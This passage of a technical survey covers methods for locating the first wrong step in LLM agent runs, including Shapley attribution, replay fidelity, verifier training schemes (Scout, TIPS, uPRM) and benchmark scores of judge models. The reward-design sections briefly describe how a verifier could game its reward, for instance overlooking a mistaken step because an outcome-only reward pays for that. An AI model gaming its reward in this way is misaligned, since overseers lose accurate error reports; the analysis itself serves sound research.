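A method that redraws one step at a time also can't divide the blame when two mistakes jointly cause a failure. Shah uses *Shapley values* for this, a rule from game theory for sharing a total among contributors. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. The failure rate is 0.09 if the agent redraws both steps, 0.30 if it redraws one and keeps the other's recorded mistake, and 1 if it keeps both mistakes. Keeping one step's mistake therefore raises the failure rate by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 when the other step is redrawn and by 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 when the other mistake is kept. The Shapley value averages the two, giving 0.455 for each step. The shares add up to 0.91, the whole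 rise in the failure rate from 0.09 to 1.

Shah's estimates on an artificial model with this structure were 0.44 and 0.45. He validated the method only on such artificial models and simulated tools, which shows that the arithmetic works but not that the method finds real agents' errors. In a real run, keeping a later action while redrawing an earlier one may make no sense, for instance if the later action edits a file that the agent no longer creates.

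### Whether the restored state is the same state

All of these methods except Choudhury's need to return the agent to an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured how well this works on AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which tools can fail at random. They saved snapshots of 24 states, restored them and compared what happened next with the live run. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

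The restored snapshots had the same contents as the originals, but runs continued from them differed from the live run in 9 of 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots did not include the current position in the sequence of pseudo-random numbers that determines when a tool fails. Saving and restoring that position removed every difference. Comparing restored copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because all the copies started from the same wrong position and agreed in all 24 states.

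How much this matters depends on the label. A success rate over many continuations only requires tool failures to occur at the right frequency, but comparing one corrected run with one original run requires them to occur at the same moments. Otherwise, a lucky tool call will look like the effect of the correction. The final verdict was the same in every case Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. They recommend that studies report how often restored states match the live run, and found no such figure for any of the methods they examined, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay.

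Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, looked at real failures. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of an older agent on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, music, payment and other applications, and re-executed the recorded code without any model. Each cell in this table is the number of runs, out of 71, that matched the archive in two separate attempts:

| What had to match | Settings as declared | Random numbers reset before each interaction |
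|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

The strictest check under the declared settings rejected 29 runs. In 25 of them, the first mismatch was only the expiry time in a printed login token; 24 of those still reached the same final state, and one ran out of time. The other four runs had different rows in the phone application's database. Ignoring printed text would let most of the rejected runs pass, but it is risky if an agent will continue from there, because the agent reads that text and may react to it.

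The strict check disproportionately rejected long runs and runs that used several applications. Under the declared settings, only 4 of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions passed, and none of the 20 that used several applications did. Resetting the random numbers raised these figures to 21 and 18. Dropping the runs that failed under the declared settings would therefore have removed most of the long runs, where locating an error is most useful. Shen and colleagues dropped the runs they could not replay, but their paper doesn't show whether those runs were unusual.

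A restored state can pass all the checks and still be incomplete. In one run that passed under both settings, Liu and Lu added the same short program to the end of each copy, which logged out of an account and then tried to use a login token from earlier in the run. One copy accepted the token. The other rejected it because its two logins had produced identical tokens, and logging out had cancelled both. An agent that continued from that copy could hit a login failure that its own steps didn't cause.

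### Tools and tests

Some tools can't be re-run safely or faithfully. A payment or an email has real effects each time, and a website may have changed since the original run. The old steps can be replayed with recorded website responses, but a new continuation may request a page that wasn't recorded. Hosted language models also vary in their output for the same input, even at temperature 0, which should always select the most likely word. Shah attributes this to rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests. This variation rules out exact comparisons between two continuations, but it doesn't harm a success rate, which averages over it.

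The test of success also has to be right. Suppose a coding benchmark's tests wrongly accept a bad solution 5% of the time. Then at least one of 8 rollouts from a prefix with no chance of real success will pass 34% of the time, and a hard label will mark the faulty step as correct. Soft labels are less affected, since the score rises only from 0 to about 0.05. Even a sound test can interfere with the replay. In 10 of Liu and Lu's runs, running AppWorld's checker before saving the databases caused the wrong databases to be saved, so a faithful replay looked like a failed one.

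Rollout labels also need a task with a known answer or a set of tests. OmegaPRM needs the answer to every question, and AgenTracer also gives the answer to its analyser. Most tasks people give agents have neither a known answer nor tests, so the labels have to come from benchmarks.

### What the label depends on

Like a prefix value, a rollout label depends on the agent that continues from the step. *SCAN* (2025) points out that this agent's own mistakes therefore affect the label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong step gets a high score if the agent corrects it later, and a correct step gets a low score if the agent fails afterwards.

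In an invented example, an agent deletes a check that it wrongly considers redundant. When a strong agent continues the run, it runs the tests, sees the failure and restores the check in 70% of continuations, while a weak agent never notices the error. The deletion is equally wrong for both, but its hard label is "correct" with the strong agent and "incorrect" with the weak one. Rollouts from a stronger model therefore hide more of the errors that a verifier should learn to recognise.

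Weak agents cause the opposite problem. Suppose the right way to fix a bug is to rewrite a difficult module, and the agent starts the rewrite at step 12 but can never finish it. All rollouts from step 12 fail, so the search labels that step as the first irrecoverable one, even though the decision was correct. The label is useful for this agent, which should try something easier, but it is wrong as a training example of an error.

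The label also depends on the step budget and the sampling settings. At a temperature near 0, the continuations are almost identical, so 32 rollouts provide little more information than one. At a higher temperature, the continuations vary more, which can produce a rare success or new mistakes.

Training changes the agent, so Choudhury collects 10,000 new runs and recomputes the labels in each of three rounds. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the step their search finds may also shift as the agent changes. A human label for the same step would still be valid because it doesn't depend on which agent continues the run.

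## Training a verifier with step labels or with outcomes alone

Labeling steps takes a lot of human reading or re-running of the agent, while a benchmark's tests already show whether a run passed. Scout learned from human labels on every step. Other researchers have trained step verifiers on outcomes alone, and one group used neither step labels nor correct answers. Most of that work is on mathematics, where the outcome is far more informative about the steps than it is in an agent's run.

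### Scout's training examples

Scout started as Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, an open model with 4 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Rahman and colleagues had labels for 2,416 coding and computer-use runs and trained Scout on 1,904 of them. They held out the scientific runs to test whether Scout's skill carries over to a new domain.

The human labels mark steps as correct or incorrect without giving reasons, but a reasoning model needs examples of reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, wrote these examples. It received each run with its labels, analyzed every step in writing, and ended with a list of verdicts. If any verdict differed from its label, it rewrote the analysis until they all matched.

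This check covers the verdicts but not the arguments for them. A model given the label that step 12 is wrong will produce an argument against step 12, even if the annotators marked it by mistake. It also sees the whole run, so its argument may rely on a test that failed ten steps later, although the label is supposed to depend on the information the agent had at the time. Withholding the labels would have been worse, because Gemini 3 Flash is poor at finding first mistakes without them and would have given Scout many wrong verdicts to train on.

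The first training stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which Scout learned to reproduce the analyses. It minimises

L = −Σₜ log P(cₜ | x, c₁…cₜ₋₁),

where x is the run with its instructions and c₁, c₂, … are the tokens of the analysis. Scout went through the data three times, with room for 128,000 tokens so that long runs would fit. This teaches the format and the general manner of checking steps. But a verdict is only a few tokens among thousands of tokens of argument, so a model can imitate the analyses well and still give the wrong verdicts.

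The second stage, reinforcement learning, scores the verdicts directly. For each run, Scout writes four analyses of its own, and a program rewards each one by comparing its verdicts with the human labels. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then makes the analyses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all four get the same reward, Scout learns nothing from that run, so the reward has to distinguish between analyses even when all of them are mostly wrong.

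### Designing the reward

Rahman and colleagues compare several rewards using two recalls. R_c is the share of the truly correct steps that Scout labels correct, and R_i is the share of the truly incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. For a run that contains a marked mistake, the reward they chose is

r = 0.7 · R_c · R_i + 0.3 · [the verdict on the whole run is right],

where the bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. For a run without a marked mistake there are no incorrect steps to recall, so the product is replaced by 1 if Scout labels every step correct and 0 otherwise.

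Suppose a run has 20 steps, of which steps 9, 10, 11 and 15 are wrong, and Scout produces these three analyses:

| Steps flagged as wrong | R_c | R_i | Exact match | Average of the recalls | Product | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 10, 11, 15 and 16 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Exact match gives a reward only when all 20 verdicts are right, so every analysis scores 0, including the one that found three of the four wrong steps. Longer runs make the problem worse, because a single wrong verdict anywhere loses the reward.

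The average of the two recalls is 0.50 for a verifier that flags nothing, and one without any skill can't expect to do better. Flagging one step at random lowers the average by 0.03 in 16 cases out of 20 and raises it by 0.125 in the other 4, so the expected change is zero. Because a random flag usually lowers the average, the analysis that flags nothing would score highest in most groups, and training would teach Scout to call every step correct.

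The product is 0 whether an analysis flags every step or none. It is less useful early in training, when all four analyses may miss every wrong step and get the same score. The run-level term fixes this by giving 0.30 to an analysis that correctly marks the run as containing a mistake. The analysis that flagged step 6 gets this credit even though step 6 was correct.

Flagging all 20 steps would also earn 0.30. This is not a good strategy in general, because a single flag in a run without a marked mistake reduces the reward from 1 to 0. Suppose Scout assigns probability q to a run containing a mistake, and that if there is one, flagging the likely steps would give a product of 0.5. Flagging then earns 0.65q on average and calling everything correct earns 1 − q, so flagging is better only if q is above 0.61. The reward therefore somewhat discourages flagging, which is reasonable if a false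 alarm means throwing away good work.

The reward has no term for the *first* wrong step. An analysis that flagged only step 9, the first wrong step, would earn 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.475. The third analysis in the table earns 0.79, even though it would send a retry to step 10. This matters more in computer use, where flawed training runs contain about 7.5 incorrect steps on average, than in coding, where they contain about 2.8. Scout still located first mistakes better than much larger judges on runs kept out of its training, and it can also help choose among finished runs.

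### Learning which prefix to blame

Jia and colleagues train a verifier without step labels by treating a solution as a *bag* of prefixes. This approach, called multiple-instance learning, is common in medical imaging, where a slide's label may show that it contains a tumour but not where. The verifier estimates the probability pₜ that each prefix contains an error, and a pooling rule combines these into one probability p̂ for the whole solution. Training minimises the cross-entropy between p̂ and the outcome, so the verifier must learn which prefixes contain errors from outcomes alone.

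Jia and colleagues tried the obvious pooling rule, which takes the largest pₜ because a solution is wrong if any prefix contains an error. The verifier's error probabilities stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. The last prefix is the entire solution, so the verifier could predict the outcome by judging that prefix alone, and it turned into an outcome model.

They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which suspicious prefixes count for more:

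p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

The temperature α controls how strongly the weights favour the most suspicious prefixes. A value near 0 gives the maximum again, and a very large value gives a plain average.

Suppose a wrong solution has five steps and its first error is at step 3. A verifier that has learned the true prefix labels outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and one that judges only the complete solution outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. Both have a maximum of 1, so a loss on the maximum is the same for both. With α = 1, the weighted average is 0.80 for the first verifier and 0.40 for the second, so the second has a higher loss. With α = 0.2, the averages are 0.996 and 0.97, so training does much less to correct the second verifier's outputs at steps 3 and 4.

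A verifier that output 1 for all five prefixes would do even better on this solution. Correct solutions prevent this, because they begin with similar sound prefixes and should have a pooled score of 0. A large α pushes the verifier harder to give high scores to sound prefixes in failed solutions, so the best value is a compromise.

Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels minimise the expected loss if α is small enough. Their proof uses a value below 0.5 for solutions of any length, and below about 0.2 for solutions of up to 20 steps. Their main experiments set α to 1.0, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They chose 1.0 because it gave the best score on one of the four parts of ProcessBench, which has human step labels. The method therefore used a few step labels to choose α, though not for training.

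The 7-billion-parameter verifier was trained on 445,000 mathematical solutions from the Math-Shepherd dataset, using only the correctness of each final answer and not the dataset's rollout labels. It had an average F1 score of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for a verifier trained on the same data with the rollout labels and 38.1 for the best competing method, which also relies on rollouts. All three scores are low, and on the hardest problems the new verifier accepted 84.6% of the sound solutions but found the first error in only 11.3% of the flawed ones.

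Jia and colleagues also tested a better run-level label. They took human step labels from PRM800K, kept only whether each solution contained any error, and trained a different, 4-billion-parameter base model on those labels. It scored 64.3, close to a verifier trained on the full step labels. They did the same with reasoning about questions from 14 subjects, including law and chemistry, and scored 46.0, against 49.5 with full step labels. So the pooling method can recover most of the benefit of step labels if the run-level label records whether the run contains an error, which is slightly different from whether the final answer is correct or a test passes.

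### Rewarding only the final verdict

In Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the verifier gives its verdicts in words. Their method, TIPS, comes partly from the people who built AgentProcessBench. The verifier reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and finally predicts whether the outcome is correct. The reward is

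r = 1 if the predicted outcome is right, and 0 otherwise.

The step labels don't affect the reward, but GRPO adjusts the probability of everything the verifier wrote, including the reasoning and the step labels. If careful checking leads to better outcome predictions, training makes careful checking more common.

One of their examples shows why this might work. A solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A small model with no training as a verifier checked the steps to judge the answer. It marked this step as wrong because the base and the exponent were swapped, and it rejected the answer.

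Fan and colleagues support the idea with a lower bound on how much the written reasoning Z reveals about the true step labels Y:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R).

D is the true outcome and R is the model's internal representation of the solution before it starts to reason. The terms are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term on the right is how uncertain the outcome is before any reasoning. The second depends on how often the final verdict is wrong (Pₑ), and the third is how uncertain the outcome would still be if every step label were known.

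Suppose success and failure are equally likely beforehand, the verifier's verdict is wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the outcome, as they nearly do in mathematics. The verifier's reasoning then contains at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits of information about the step labels. If the step labels left 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, which is more plausible for an agent, the bound would be negative and would guarantee nothing.

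The bound guarantees at most one bit of information, because a pass or fail contains no more than that. Picking one step out of 20 equally likely steps takes 4.3 bits. The theory therefore explains why outcome training might encourage some checking of steps, but not why the verifier finds the right step. Most of that ability probably comes from the base model, and the training makes the model use it more reliably.

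The experiments fit this explanation. Training raised the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it reasoned and by 0.7 points when it had to output its labels without reasoning. The results also depended on the base model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its step-checking score peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model improved at both. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

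TIPS used 3,200 labelled solutions to raise a 4-billion-parameter thinking model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. Scout started from the same model. Two older outcome-only methods, trained on 197,000 solutions, scored 45.3 and 41.5, but they used a version of the model that doesn't reason at length. TIPS scored 77.7 with that version.

The gains on agent runs were much smaller. On AgentProcessBench, the same thinking model correctly identified the first error in 49.1% of runs, up from 43.7%. Two other models rose from 42.5% to 45.0% and from 41.5% to 46.0%. Results also varied by type of task. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 31.6% to 48.8% on GAIA but dropped from 56.8% to 53.6% on a question-answering set.

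These runs average fewer than nine steps, so the test gives little evidence about runs of 30 or 60 steps. Judging by the percentages, runs without any error also seem to count towards the score, so part of the gain may come from recognising clean runs rather than locating errors. Fan and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the way agents fail. A run may fail because the agent explored unproductively or never looked something up, and then no visible step is clearly wrong.

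### Training without labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor correct answers. Their method, uPRM, takes its signal from a language model's own expectations. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step, and then measure how strongly the language model expects those signs. The score for an error at step j is

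S(j) = log pⱼ⁻ + Σ_{t<j} log pₜ⁺,

where pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step t, scaled to add up to 1. For a solution without errors, every step gets a plus.

Suppose a solution has three steps and the model gives a plus probability of 0.9 after the first, 0.4 after the second and 0.5 after the third. Without the logarithms, the scores are 0.10 for a first error at step 1, 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for step 2, 0.18 for step 3 and 0.18 for no error, so step 2 is the most plausible first error.

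The method scores several solutions at once by putting them one after another in the same text, so the earlier solutions and their proposed signs serve as examples for judging the later ones. But if the proposed signs place the error at the same position in every solution, the model picks up the pattern and the joint score rises, whether or not the errors are really there. Gadetsky and colleagues added a correction for this.

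They then trained a verifier, built from the same language model, to propose error positions with a high joint score. The objective also rewards the verifier for spreading out its guesses, so that it doesn't settle on one answer too early. Once trained, the verifier reads one solution at a time. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for the same verifier trained on human labels.

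uPRM started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. On the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest, it scored 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8. The same language model scored 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6 when it judged each solution separately with the formula above. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the joint scoring for the improvement, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because uPRM was also trained, unlike the judge.

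Training can make the language model's judgments more consistent but can't correct an error the model always accepts, because nothing outside the model checks its expectations. Long runs would also be difficult, because the probability of "no error" is a product over all the steps, so it shrinks as the run gets longer even if every step is sound. Joint scoring also requires several runs to fit in one text, and Gadetsky and colleagues name the length of text a model can handle as a limitation even for mathematics.

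| Method | Labels used in training | Base model | Average ProcessBench F1 | Comparison in the same study | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted prefixes | Correctness of 445,000 final answers | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 40.2 | 38.1 for the best competing method | Mathematics; a variant on questions from 14 subjects |
| TIPS | Outcomes of 3,200 solutions | Qwen3 Thinking, 4 billion | 85.2 | 60.3 before training | Mathematics and short agent runs |
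| uPRM | None | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 48.4 | 37.2 for the same model as a judge | Mathematics |

The scores in different rows can't show which method is best, because the base models differ in strength. TIPS started from a thinking model that already scored 60.3, more than the other two methods reached after training.

### What an outcome can reveal about a step

A math solution is usually wrong exactly when one of its steps is wrong, so a verifier trained on enough solutions can learn which kinds of step occur only in wrong solutions.

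The same inference is much weaker for agents. In Rahman and colleagues' data, coding runs that pass contain a marked mistake almost as often as runs that fail, so learning that a run failed hardly changes the probability that it contains a mistake. The outcome is more informative in computer use, where failed runs contain a mistake more than twice as often as solved ones.

Jia and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter by replacing some of the correct solutions in their training data with flawed ones still labelled correct. With 20% replaced, the ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. This is reassuring for computer use, where a similar share of solved runs contain a mistake, but in coding the share is more than twice as high. The test also did not cover the opposite mismatch, failed runs without any marked mistake, which make up about half of the coding failures.

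Outcome training and step training can teach a verifier opposite behaviors. Suppose an agent deletes a necessary check at step 8, sees a test fail, restores the check and solves the task. Scout's reward is highest if it flags step 8 and reports that the run contains a mistake. TIPS gives a reward of 1 for reporting that the outcome is correct, so a verifier may learn to overlook step 8 because that is the easiest way to earn the reward. That might not matter for choosing among finished runs, but it makes the verifier worse at finding first errors.

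The other main difficulty is errors that always occur together. Suppose that whenever an agent misreads an error message, it then runs the same failing command three times. Outcomes can't show which of the two errors caused the failure, because no run contains one without the other. The repeated command is easier to recognise, so an outcome-trained verifier will probably flag it and miss the earlier misreading.

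This is a risk in agent runs because wrong steps cluster, and later ones often result from earlier ones. Rahman and colleagues used language models as judges, which classed 35% of faulty actions as fresh errors and the rest as following from an earlier mistake. The judges classed 69% of reasoning errors as fresh. The share of fresh errors fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

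A verifier trained on outcomes alone can also mistake sound steps for errors, for a similar reason. The proof by Jia and colleagues assumes that no group of sound prefixes occurs almost exclusively in flawed solutions, so any sound prefix must have a reasonable chance of leading to a solution without errors. If an agent always installs a missing library first on a type of task that it never solves, the installation appears only in failed runs, and training doesn't penalize the verifier for marking it as an error.

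More runs of the same kind don't solve either problem, because the data must include runs in which the agent makes one of the paired errors without the other, or solves the task it usually fails. Such runs can come from changing a single step and re-running the agent, or from a stronger agent. A human reader doesn't need these extra runs, because the agent's thought at the step where it misread the message shows where its reasoning went wrong.

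## How accurately the first error is found in long runs

On Traverse, Rahman and colleagues' benchmark of long runs, the best of six general-purpose judges found the labelled first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Accuracy on other benchmarks ranges from under 3% to over 50%. Those benchmarks differ in run length, in which step counts as right, and in how often making the same guess for every run would be right, so a higher figure often means an easier test.

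### Scoring a predicted step

Every metric compares a predicted step number t̂ with the labelled step m:

- *Exact-step accuracy* is the share of runs with t̂ = m.
- *Accuracy within k steps* is the share with |t̂ − m| ≤ k.
- *Mean absolute error* is the average of |t̂ − m|.
- *First-error F1* combines accuracy on flawed runs with accuracy on clean ones.

Suppose four runs each have a labelled error at step 12, and a verifier answers 12, 14, 35 and "no error". Its exact-step accuracy is 25% and its accuracy within three steps is 50%. Its mean absolute error is 8.3 steps if the run where it named no step is left out, and nearly all of that comes from the answer of 35. Zhang and colleagues, who built LongRCA Bench, average this error only over valid answers, so a method can lower its mean error by failing to answer on the hardest runs. Their accuracy figures count a missing answer as wrong.

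None of these metrics shows whether a wrong prediction falls before or after the actual error, although this matters for a retry. An agent that returns to two steps before the error redoes a little correct work, while one that returns to two steps after it keeps the error.

First-error F1 comes from ProcessBench, which set the task for mathematics: name the first wrong step of a solution, or declare the solution sound. If a is the share of flawed solutions where the verifier names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts, then

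F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A verifier that accepts everything accepts all the sound solutions (b = 1) but locates no errors (a = 0), so its F1 is 0. On the hardest problems, the outcome-trained verifier of Jia and colleagues accepted most of the sound solutions but located few of the errors, for an F1 of about 20. LongRCA Bench and Who&When contain only failed runs, so b is undefined and false alarms don't lower a verifier's score.

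### Six judges on Traverse

Rahman and colleagues gave six large models the task, the whole finished run and a definition of an error. Each model returned the number of the first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 for "no error". The table gives percentages for the runs with a marked mistake: 306 in software engineering (averaging 28 steps), 541 in computer use (35 steps) and 38 in scientific data analysis (12 steps).

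| Judge | Software, exact | Software, within 3 | Computer use, exact | Computer use, within 3 | Science, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 45.8 | 29.9 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2 | 17.3 | 24.6 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 32.3 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9 | 31.5 | 27.7 | 46.8 | 36.8 |
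| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1 | 32.4 | 22.7 | 39.9 | 52.6 |

No judge leads on every type of task, and some gaps are tiny. For example, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini 3 Flash on computer use by one run out of 541.

Some of the low scores come from judges answering "no error" on flawed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 68% of the flawed software runs, which capped its score at 32%. When it named a step in a flawed run, it was right 23% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro named a step in 71% of the flawed software runs and was right in 38% of those cases. So even a judge that always detected the failure would probably miss the labelled step more than half the time.

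The judges also flagged many clean runs. Based on the published precision and recall, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about half of the clean software runs. Its first-error F1 on software would then be about 35, and Claude Opus 4.6's about 13. The TIPS verifier scored 85.2 on the short solutions of ProcessBench.

Counting answers within three steps of the first error as correct raises the scores a lot, from 21.9% to 48.7% for GPT-5.5 in software engineering. Part of that gain is automatic, because this range covers seven steps and the runs average 28. Two different steps picked at random from a 28-step run are within three steps of each other 21% of the time. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro named the wrong step in a flawed software run, they were that close to the first error about 45% of the time. So Rahman and colleagues seem right that the models can tell roughly where a run goes wrong, though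 less well than the doubled scores suggest.

Some of the tolerance scores for science are too high. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 22 of the 38 flawed science runs, but its published score for locating the mistake within three steps corresponds to 29 runs. The extra seven are almost certainly runs where it answered −1, meaning no mistake, and the scoring program treated −1 as a step number. A mistake at step 0, 1 or 2 is within three steps of −1, so the judge got credit for missing it. Three other judges' science scores have the same problem. The effect should be small in software engineering, where half of the marked mistakes come at step 14 or later.

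### What Scout's results support

Rahman and colleagues tested Scout, their trained verifier, on 258 coding and computer-use runs kept out of its training, 133 of them flawed. They say Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the larger judges, both on these runs and on the held-out science runs. The preprint gives no accuracy figures for Scout at locating first mistakes in either test, so the size of its lead is unknown. The separate contribution of the reinforcement-learning stage, which the test plan was meant to measure, is also unknown.

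The test sets also limit what such figures could establish. An accuracy of 30% on the 133 flawed runs would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, and an accuracy of 50% on the 38 science runs would have a standard error of 8. Four-fifths of the held-out runs are from computer use, so the software result would come from only 51 runs, some of which contain no error. The science runs test whether the skill transfers to a new subject, but they average 12 steps, so they provide little evidence about long runs in that subject.

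A small model could still plausibly learn to find the first error. Scout chose better among finished attempts than two Gemini models did, and that result is backed by numbers. But choosing the best of several attempts requires only judging each whole run well, not finding its first error.

### Different tasks under similar names

Other benchmarks share the vocabulary of first or decisive errors but set different tasks:

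| Benchmark | What the judge must give | Size | Average length | Exact-step result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traverse | The first mistake, or "no error" | 1,423 runs, 885 with a mistake | 28 to 35 steps, 12 in science | 26.8%, 32.3% and 63.2% for the best judge in each domain |
| LongRCA Bench | The earliest decisive error never repaired, and the responsible role | 1,140 failed runs | 156 steps | 13.2% for the best existing method, 24.1% for the benchmark's own |
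| Who&When | The decisive error and the responsible agent | 184 failed runs | 22 steps | Up to 52% on short runs and 39% on longer ones |
| AgentProcessBench | A label for every step | 1,000 runs | Under 9 steps | 49.1% for a TIPS verifier |
| ToolPRMBench | The better of two next actions | 984 cases | One decision per case | None |

A high score on ToolPRMBench does not show that a model can find a faulty step, because the benchmark has no task that tests this. The AgentProcessBench figure probably includes credit for recognising runs without errors. Descriptions of the target step vary even on Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines it as the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, but omits the benchmark's requirement that correcting the action would have made the run succeed.

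### Searching a long log

Zhang and colleagues compared six methods on LongRCA Bench, all using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *All-at-once*, in which the model reads the whole log in a single prompt, found the labelled step in 7.6% of runs. Reading the log step by step found it in 5.3%, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log judged to contain the error found it in 3.4%. FALAT, which traces dependencies between decisions, tool outputs and messages, found it in 2.8%. ECHO, which combines summaries at several levels of detail with votes from several analysts, did best of these five, at 13.2%.

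Their own method, RCTA, needs no training. It reaches 24.1% in four stages:

1. It cuts the log into segments, and the model summarises each one and proposes suspicious steps.
2. It arranges the summaries into an outline and retrieves the original text of up to 80 candidate steps.
3. It adds any earlier instruction that one agent gave another about that work.
4. In a final call, the model compares instructions with actions and names the step where the error entered.

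In tests on LongRCA-Mini, a sample of 200 runs, the method retrieved excerpts that included the labelled step in 63% of runs, but its final answer was right in only 28%. Retrieval therefore missed more than a third of the errors, and the model failed to identify more than half of those that were retrieved.

Adding the instructions that agents gave each other raised RCTA's accuracy from 24.4% to 51.2% in the 41 runs where the labelled step was itself such an instruction. In 39 runs that contained instructions but had the error elsewhere, its accuracy was 28.2% with or without them. RCTA also follows the annotators' rule of blaming a faulty instruction rather than the agent that carried it out, so some of its lead may come from following the same rule. A coding agent that works alone has no such instructions to retrieve.

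RCTA's answers also vary between repetitions. Zhang and colleagues applied it three times to the same 30 runs, and its accuracy was 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%. It picked the same step in two repetitions only 50% to 57% of the time. A difference of a few points between methods that were each tested once therefore means little, but RCTA's 11-point lead over ECHO on the full benchmark of 1,140 runs is much larger than that.

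### Models from mid-2026

Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models on LongRCA-Mini. These are the exact-step accuracies, in percent:

| Model | All-at-once | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5 | 13.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

When the model read the log in one go, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better still, at 27.0%, when it searched the log with RCTA. The four strongest models all scored between 27% and 32% with RCTA, so using a better model added little. The two methods were not compared at equal cost, since RCTA calls the model once per segment, plus at least two more times.

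Results on Who&When are higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent commercial models by prompting them directly. On the benchmark's algorithm-generated part, where runs average 9 steps, the models scored between 42.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra), with Claude Opus 5 at 50.8%. On the hand-crafted part, where runs average 29 steps, they scored between 25.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) and 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8), with Opus 5 at 35.7%. The benchmark's original 2025 study reported 25.5% and 8.8% on these two parts, respectively.

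That is real progress, but the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs. Each run in the hand-crafted part counts for 3.6 points, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one run.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests on the hand-crafted runs, the seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, scored between 0% and 10.7%, and the worst commercial model scored more than twice as high as the best of them. These results seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that larger models do not reliably do better and its description of the commercial models' advantage on these runs as modest.

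They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations at the end of each step, to pick out the labelled step. More surprisingly, the probe for Qwen 7B found 47.6% of the errors in the short runs, while the model itself found 12.7% when given the same prompt as the commercial models. The small model apparently represents something about the error that it leaves out of its answer. The probe had the advantage of training on labels from the same benchmark, and it may have learned some of the annotators' habits along with the signs of a mistake.

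### Does length itself make the task harder?

Rahman and colleagues argue that judges find the first error less accurately in longer runs, because the best judge scored 63.2% on short science runs and only 26.8% on long software runs. But the two sets also differ in subject, in agents and in where the mistakes fall. Flawed computer-use runs are longer on average than flawed software runs (35 steps against 28), yet all six judges did better on them. Rahman and colleagues also say that localization error is largest on the longest runs within each domain. That would be much better evidence, but the preprint has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

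LongRCA Bench has enough long runs for a closer look. Zhang and colleagues divided it into five groups by number of steps:

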